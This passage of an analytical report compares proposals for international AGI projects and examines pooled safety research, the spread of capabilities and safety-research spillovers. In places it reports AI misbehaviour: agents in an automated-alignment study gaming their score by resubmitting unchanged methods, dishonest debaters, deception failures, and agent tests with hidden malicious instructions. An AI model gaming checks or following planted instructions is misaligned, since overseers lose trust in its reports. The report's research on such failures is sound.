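Members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved the run and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. In a separate note, MacAskill argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and should encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. That might reduce the incentive to race and make companies less hostile to the project, though he is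 unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the helpful ones.

The arrangement would be temporary. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

### Which designs remove a rival

The table compares MAGIC and the Intelsat plan with Brundage's four-step project and the Centre for Future Generations' European institution.

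| | MAGIC | Four-step CERN for AI | European CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Open to all countries, with the United States and China as possible sponsors | Companies and countries, starting with the United States and close partners | EU and associated countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada; others later | United States and eight allies; other countries and companies can buy in |
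| **Voting** | Not specified | Not settled; wider approval for riskier decisions | Board of member governments; supermajorities for strategic decisions | By equity, with 52% for the United States; extra conditions for major decisions |
| **Forbidden outside** | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing at first; possibly frontier training later | Nothing | Unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| **Who holds the weights** | MAGIC | The project, in secure data centres; others may get weaker models | The institution, which would publish or license them when safe enough | Founders, each with part of the encrypted weights |
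| **Who profits** | Member countries | Not settled | The institution and its partner companies, possibly also members | Shareholders, including countries in good standing |
| **Main aim** | Safety | Security and safety, then widely shared capability | Trustworthy AI and European competitiveness | Safe AGI that no single country controls |

Only MAGIC and the Intelsat plan would remove rivals by rule, by giving the joint project exclusive rights. Brundage's project would remove them gradually, as companies moved their frontier work into it. Until then, a company that contributed 3 per cent of its computing power would still be using the other 97 per cent to race. The safety laboratory Chatham House describes would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged.

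The European institution, the bridge-power partnership and the "Airbus for AI" would each add a developer if they succeeded. The Centre for Future Generations wants this because it thinks the world needs several centres of innovation that serve democratic values. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an additional team usually makes the race more dangerous. The effect is greatest when the new team is close to the leader, and a European laboratory would start far behind. According to the Paris Peace Forum, which published the bridge-power blueprint, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the European institution's budget for three years.

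The new laboratory would therefore probably have little effect on the race at first, and more as it neared its goal. It could still be worth building if its safety research helped every developer, or if its standards shamed others into improving theirs. But a laboratory could provide both benefits without trying to reach the frontier.

Exclusive rights are also limited because they bind only those who accept them. Most of the allies that would join the United States under the Intelsat plan are not its closest competitors in AI, so the plan would ease the race within the West mainly by stopping American companies from competing with one another. It would help with China only if pooling lengthened the lead over China or if the shared benefits gave it less reason to race.

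### Who would control a single project?

Hadshar and Davidson's main objection is that a project with no rivals would be very powerful. With several AGI developers, each has the expertise to notice if another is hiding something, and each has to sell good products cheaply to keep its customers. A single project would face neither this scrutiny nor this competition. It would also work more closely with the American government, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five. A small group inside it could keep the best systems for itself, or secretly make them loyal to one person, and use them to seize power.

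Defenders reply that one organisation can develop a technology without one group controlling it. Brundage would combine AI capabilities in one project but distribute decision-making, with public input on how the AI behaves and perhaps some randomly chosen decision-makers. Hadshar and Davidson themselves suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. They do not think such measures are enough, because a monopoly that ignored its own rules might lose nothing, with no competitors to take its business.

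The Intelsat plan includes physical safeguards meant to address this. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all founders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. If these safeguards worked, they would be much harder to ignore than a voting rule. But MacAskill proposes the decryption rule only "if technically feasible". The rule would also fail if the host country could copy the weights while a model was running, and when Brundage wrote his proposal, the protected parts of AI chips were too small to hold a full-sized model.

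Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", although they call this very uncertain. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project. They disagree partly because Hadshar and Davidson mainly compare one project with several, while much of MacAskill's case is that a coalition is safer than the United States alone. A person could accept both arguments, opposing centralisation while it is avoidable and favouring a coalition if it is not. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

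### One point of failure, and a slow one

If there is only one project, a theft or a technical mistake could be disastrous. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a single project would be better protected against theft. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. They think centralising is more likely to keep model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. Brundage would limit the damage from any one leak by dividing the project's secret methods among different teams, although he recognises that too much secrecy could make outsiders distrust the project.

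Technical mistakes are harder to guard against, because a single laboratory may commit to a single approach. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest an alternative: a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The network would be somewhat less secure and harder to control than a single site.

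International bodies also have a reputation for slow administration. Brundage acknowledges that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and he wants a plan for winding it down if it does. The Centre for Future Generations would use a legal form called a Joint Undertaking, partly because EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, began operating ten months after it was proposed. But the EU's auditors reported that EuroHPC had difficulty recruiting specialists and had only 36 staff. To avoid delays, MacAskill would have few founders, let the United States settle routine questions and hire existing AI companies to do the development.

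A slow project gives safety researchers more time if it has a true monopoly, but if it has rivals, it loses the lead that was supposed to let it delay for safety work. MAGIC could therefore tolerate a good deal of bureaucracy if its ban on rival projects held, while a coalition competing with China could tolerate much less.

### Leaving out China

The United States and China could sponsor MAGIC together, and all other countries could join. MacAskill does not include China as a founder of his proposed project because he presumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it more likely that China joins later. He acknowledges that a project run by democracies is less likely to include China than one under the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

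Hadshar and Davidson think an exclusively Western project would probably intensify the race. China might merge its AI projects, try harder to steal model weights, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. In that case the coalition's lead might not grow.

The Intelsat plan offers China a reason not to respond in this way. If China refrained from unapproved frontier training and attacks on members, it would receive access to some models, trade in AI products, promises about its sovereignty and some equity. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive only roughly 0.9 per cent of the project. It could buy more, but it would still be accepting American control of the most important technology.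 The penalty for refusing is exclusion from AI-related trade, which might persuade China to comply or convince it that it needs its own AGI. If China can be persuaded to believe the promises about sovereignty, they may therefore matter more than the equity.

Brundage thinks the project cannot put off the question of China for long. He hopes Chinese participation will become possible if the early work on security is open and goes well, but he does not claim to have solved the problem.

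### Why would the leading country join?

The United States could try to build AGI without sharing control, so any joint programme has to offer it something in return. MacAskill lists shared costs, foreign talent and, most concretely, a secure supply of chips. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States had the technology to launch communications satellites without help, but for AI it relies on a Taiwanese chipmaker, TSMC, and a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, ASML. This gives its allies more to bargain with than they had over satellites in 1964. But AGI would have far greater military importance than satellites did, so the United States might be less willing to share it.

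Companies would also have to agree, or be made to. Brundage suggests that they might prefer a joint project to nationalisation or very strict regulation, and that chipmakers and data centre builders could earn a great deal from the project.

MacAskill also says allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or start their own AGI programme and cut corners to catch up. Some might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States. Several of them would make the race worse if allies carried them out, and even an empty threat to sell China the equipment could strengthen the American case for hurrying.

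Whether these inducements would work depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity or the internet, sharing the costs may be the main attraction, and MacAskill thinks a joint project is less likely. If they expect AI to improve explosively within a year or so, they might accept much larger concessions, and frightened allies might demand much more. MacAskill thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view. He describes his plan as "work-in-progress", expects many details to be wrong, and does not currently intend to develop it further. He published it partly so that a worked-out design would exist if an event suddenly changed political opinion.

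## Does pooling countries and disciplines make safety research faster?

Countries can pool safety research without building AGI together, and several already do. How far pooling can bring forward *S*, the date when adequate safety methods arrive, depends on what is slowing the research.

### What pooling could save

If two laboratories would otherwise each develop the same test for deception, sharing it saves one of them the work. A joint programme can also lend out scarce specialists and try each method on more kinds of model, which matters because a method that works on one company's model may fail on another's.

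These savings apply only to work that people can divide. Suppose adequate safety methods are 48 months away, and half of that time goes on steps that must be done in order, such as experiments that each depend on the result of the last. Doubling the number of researchers halves the other 24 months, so the methods are ready after 36 months. Doubling it again saves only six more months, and no number of researchers could finish in under 24. This invented example generously assumes that nobody loses time to coordination.

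The main reason to bring in other disciplines is that a new idea can make some of the steps unnecessary, which adding people cannot do.

### Methods from other fields

Safety engineers write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. A safety case makes a developer state its assumptions, so critics can challenge them one at a time. But the format doesn't supply the evidence. An engineer may know how often a valve fails, while nobody has comparable figures for how often a new AI model will deceive its users.

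Formal methods, a branch of computer science, can prove that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. The difficulty for AI is writing the specification. "Never write outside this area of memory" is easy to state in mathematics, but "never mislead the user" isn't. Proofs may therefore be useful sooner for the software that confines an AI system than for the system itself.

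Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem needs, including what a weak checker can verify with help from a stronger party it doesn't trust. Researchers have used it to design *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the basic result that debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question. A computer can solve PSPACE problems with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after an impractically long time. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

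The mathematics of debate assumes that an honest debater can expose a false argument. In practice, a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument whose flaw its opponent cannot find in a reasonable time. A newer version, prover-estimator debate, addresses this problem under certain assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the newer version's guarantees hold only on average, and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work used. The method could therefore still fail on the questions where an AI has most reason to deceive.

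Psychology can show whether people are good judges. A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for judges' prior beliefs. It reports that debate helped people correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models, which would be cheaper judges. Less confident judges benefited more.

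Economists contribute *mechanism design*, the study of how to set rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants even when they know more than the rule-maker. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying mechanism design to AI. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes their question as how to encourage honesty and obedience in agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. They also study when an AI should forget, an option that designers of rules for people do not have.

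### The Alignment Project

Bergemann and Morris have a grant from the Alignment Project, an international fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund grew from just over £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power and advice from AISI's staff. To attract newcomers, AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the agenda into questions for particular disciplines.

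AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in eight countries. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. The number of applications suggests that many researchers would work on alignment if someone paid them, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected projects would have been useful.

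It is too early to judge the results. The project has begun to publish papers, such as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), but these are weak evidence that adequate safety methods will arrive sooner.

The funding has also been irregular. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August applications were closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. An economist considering a move into alignment may want more than one round of funding to rely on.

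The Alignment Project is large for its field but small beside other public spending. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. ARIA, a British research agency that also backs the project, had committed £59 million to one programme, Safeguarded AI.

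### Agreeing on priorities

Researchers in different countries are less likely to duplicate work or leave gaps if they agree on what needs doing. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, and went through several rounds of comments and revision. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment.

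After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

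It is encouraging that American and Chinese experts can agree on a research agenda, but agreeing on priorities doesn't settle who does what. Two laboratories can endorse the same agenda and still run the same experiment. Bengio and colleagues also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Faster research would not have given developers in those cases the stronger reasons they needed to use these methods.

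### Testing models together

National AI institutes have gone further by sharing the work. Their international network published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test across languages in February 2025, and a test in July 2025 of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained hidden malicious instructions, and others were ambiguous enough for a careless agent to cause harm. Human annotators and two other models graded the results.

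The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. The AI graders disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and language, and were usually more lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which a single institute without speakers of these languages would have struggled to discover. Among the other members, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, France tried different instructions for the grader, and Korea found that changing how randomly a model chooses its words had no significant effect on the results.

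The pass rates are less informative than they look. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and translation errors sometimes broke the tools. An agent could fail the ambiguous tasks through incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, and in English about 30 per cent of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they did improve their methods between rounds. For the third test, they used a second AI grader and kept the AI grades off the annotators' main sheet. The network has since published guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

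Pooling the work did not give every member the ability to test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of each of the ten members in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the tests, so national wealth does not explain which members ran models. The records cannot show whether either country chose its role. Either way, a member that only translates and annotates adds language skills to the network but not another team that could run experiments in parallel. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

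### What studies of scientific teams suggest

Research on science in general supports mixing disciplines more clearly than it supports large teams. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often introduced ideas that redirected later work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million papers. Papers that added a few unusual combinations of sources to otherwise conventional ones were twice as likely to be highly cited, and teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to add such combinations.

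The difficulty of coordinating reduces the gains from pooling. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, examined 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects involving more universities reported fewer results, largely because their members did less to coordinate. Mixing disciplines also takes time. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied nearly 900 scientists and 32,000 articles, and found that interdisciplinary work attracted more citations but led to fewer papers.

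These findings apply only loosely to AI safety. They show correlations, and teams that choose harder problems may differ in other ways. Citations also measure attention rather than whether a method works, and a safety method has to work on a system that may act to defeat it. Still, the findings support funding many small teams to find new approaches, as the Alignment Project does, and using larger joint efforts to develop and test approaches that already look promising. They give little reason to expect a large interdisciplinary programme to produce results quickly.

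### Access to the models

Newcomers from other fields also need models to study. Many safety questions require inspecting a model's internal workings, but most outsiders can only send questions to a leading model and read its answers. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects, and none documented access to a company's model before release or to the internals of a proprietary one. The Alignment Project can offer free credits for using a model, which reduce the cost of asking questions but do not give access to its internals. A theorist working on debate may need little equipment at first, but someone testing whether a training method removes deception needs a model to train.

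### Automated safety researchers

Developers have these models and can also use them to do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested how well this works. Each team of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score on several public tests and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

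The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and on a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, each spending up to eight hours on one failure. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the researchers received $150.

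Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The volunteers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and they may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours the agents through luck alone.

When the agents could no longer read one another's findings, they achieved 17.1 per cent of the possible safety improvement on flattery, down from 23.3 per cent. This suggests that sharing results helps automated researchers too, although each setup was run only once. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference across 30 runs with such ideas and 30 without. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. However, the ideas all came from people who already worked on AI safety, so the experiment does not show what an economist or a complexity theorist might have added.

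In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. Few outsiders could attempt such an experiment, because it requires an unfinished frontier model to train.

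The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A monitor caught these cases, but the agents were not trying hard to hide them. Chen and colleagues warn that progress could slow on failures that appear only during days of work, because each experiment would take much longer. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

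All this depends on a reliable score, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that without one, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the work.

If the agents keep improving, adding people to searches that a machine can score will save little time. People will be more useful for deciding what to measure and for checking work that a machine cannot score. Chen and colleagues found that agents optimising for a single test produced methods that did not generalise, so new tests from other countries and disciplines could make the agents' work more reliable. Independent teams may also catch errors that agents running on the same model share, if developers give those teams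 enough access.

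## How can shared progress shorten the safety margin?

The access that lets outside researchers check a model can also help rivals match it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the developer that had it first to others. It can shorten both the leader's lead and the time before anyone can build AGI, which are the two parts of the safety margin. A joint programme is responsible for this only to the extent that its members' progress would not have spread without it.

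### How a capability spreads

A published method gives readers an idea and often the settings that made it work. Readers still need computing power, data and engineers to use it, so publication helps strong rivals more than weak ones. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, in China, published residual networks, a design for very deep neural networks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the design as a great advance at the frontier of the field. Large language models still use its central idea, whichever country they come from.

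A developer that releases a model's weights gives away more, because recipients can run the model without paying to train it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company that controls access to its model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses these options once the weights are public. Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests still works after release, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. However, the weights don't reveal the data and methods used to train the model, so recipients still have to work out how to train a better one.

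Rivals can learn from a model without having its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described a test of this in its 2025 report on its reasoning model R1. It trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, and the smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's outputs, the model solved 47 per cent. Any company that sells access to a model therefore gives its customers some of what they need to imitate the model.

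A distilled model mainly learns the abilities that appear in its teacher's outputs. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. The American models could have refused most requests to attack software, leaving few examples to copy. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the capabilities they block.

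Staff who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed approaches, which papers rarely report. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft Research Asia, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open models. His career shows how a joint laboratory can train the founders of future competitors, though it doesn't mean that he took any secrets with him. A multinational programme would have the same problem whenever visiting researchers went home. MAGIC's ban on joining similar projects addresses this problem but makes the work less attractive.

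A larger pool of participants also gives thieves more targets. Suppose each site that holds a model's weights has a 5 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To bring this down to 5 per cent, each site would have to cut its risk to about 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real thief would probably look for the weakest site instead of trying them at random. A programme can avoid the problem by keeping the weights in one place, or by dividing the keys among members so that a thief has to rob several of them.

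*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any country's advantage short-lived.

Finally, a rival can learn that an approach works, which saves it the money it would have spent finding out. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. By contrast, DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering, though DeepSeek's model did not fully catch up. OpenAI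 had published little about how it trained o1-preview. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of learning that it worked. But a joint programme cannot easily keep rivals from learning this way, because it would have to hide its successes as well as its methods.

### How long the advantage lasts

The best recent measurements compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in capability was 8 points on the index, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

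The four-month estimate uses a lenient standard for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When it required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

AISI directly measured the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer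 lag on cyber skills for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

| Skill | Source | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills | AISI | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
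| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Between AISI's two measurements, the gap in cyber skills narrowed, while the gap in general capability measured by Epoch AI widened slightly. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests than AISI's, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the gap in cyber skills has widened again.

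These estimates of the gap between open and closed models could be too low or too high. Epoch AI thinks it may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't release all of their best models. AISI probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't try to get their best possible performance. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

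A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Both models could still be only a few months behind, because the frontier had advanced a long way in that time.

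Spreading a capability also makes it cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. When a capability becomes open, many more people can afford to use it, including people the original developer would have refused.

### What the lag means for a leader that stops

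Suppose the leading developer stops improving its models to work on safety. If open models lag by four months, anyone could download a model as capable as the leader's latest release about four months later. In the earlier example, where safety methods arrive 12 months after AGI, a four-month pause would cover at most a third of the gap. The leader would also need some of that time to restart development, unless it was willing to lose its place. Other American companies with closed models could pass it well before the open models caught up.

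But the lag could also understate how long a leader can wait. It measures how quickly others reproduce what the leader has already released, and going further than the leader is harder than catching up with it. The leader may also have an unreleased model that is months ahead of its public ones. If it stopped releasing models, its followers would have no new outputs to copy or successes to imitate. They would probably slow down, but nobody knows by how much because no leading developer has stopped for long enough to find out.

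If a leader has already shared its best methods before it pauses, its followers need less help from it and can continue at nearly full speed. A joint programme that intends to pause near AGI therefore has a reason to limit what capabilities it shares beforehand, even with allies, unless every recipient has agreed to pause too.

The lag is also useful if nobody stops. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Companies and governments with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable open model without safeguards. Defenders can do more in this time if they get early access, but it ends once the models' weights are released. A lag of four to seven months may be long enough to repair important software but too short to pass a law or replace old hospital equipment.

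### When safety research sells chatbots

Sharing only safety research may not avoid these problems, because some of it produces a *capability spillover*, meaning that part of the result also makes AI systems more capable or useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF addresses a basic safety problem, which is that people often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system. Instead, they compare pairs of its outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each output a score that predicts these choices. If outputs *A* and *B* have scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers *A* is

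1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))).

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when *A* is ahead by 1. The developer adjusts the scores until they fit people's choices, then trains the original system to produce outputs with high scores.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with little human effort. The team, which included safety researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining one mathematically. The training used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

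Five years later, OpenAI used the method to make language models follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The new models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which became extremely popular and led competitors to invest heavily in their own products.

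RLHF mostly made the model more useful. It added little to the model's knowledge and slightly worsened performance on some standard tests, but people could now get what they wanted by asking for it, which made the model much easier to sell. The resulting revenue and competition led to larger models, so a safety method may have made AGI possible sooner without directly advancing capability very much.

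People disagree about how much of this to blame on safety research. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that others would increasingly have developed the technique anyway, and that safety researchers account for only a small part of progress in capability. This is plausible, since companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. But the argument also reduces the credit the research deserves for safety. If companies would have invented RLHF a few months later, its early publication brought forward both the capability gains and the safety benefits by a few months at most.

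A joint programme may therefore add little to safety by sharing a method that companies would pay to develop themselves, and doing so could help rivals sell their products sooner. Public money is better spent on methods that make systems safer without attracting customers, although the programme's members may then have to require companies to use them.

### Telling safety from capability

Developers often cannot foresee a spillover because their safety tests may also measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this was. They scored 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical technique, principal component analysis, to give each model one overall capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They checked whether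 models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

In the table, 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative figure means more capable models were usually less safe.

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
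| Giving answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting automatically written attempts to bypass safeguards (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so MT-Bench measured capability as well as many tests designed to do so. A company could raise its score on such a safety benchmark by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

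Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, because it also depends on how many answers are right. A measure that isolates the match between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. A joint programme could therefore choose tests whose scores are harder to improve by adding capability.

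Researchers often test methods such as debate by checking whether the judge reaches the right answer on difficult questions. In the study, scores on two of the question sets they use correlated with capability at 77.7 and 88.8 per cent. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method would make a model more honest when it has a reason to deceive.

These correlations compare whole models, so they cannot show whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable. A method could improve truthfulness without improving capability, even if the two usually rise together. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. And the models they tested, which included Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the frontier.

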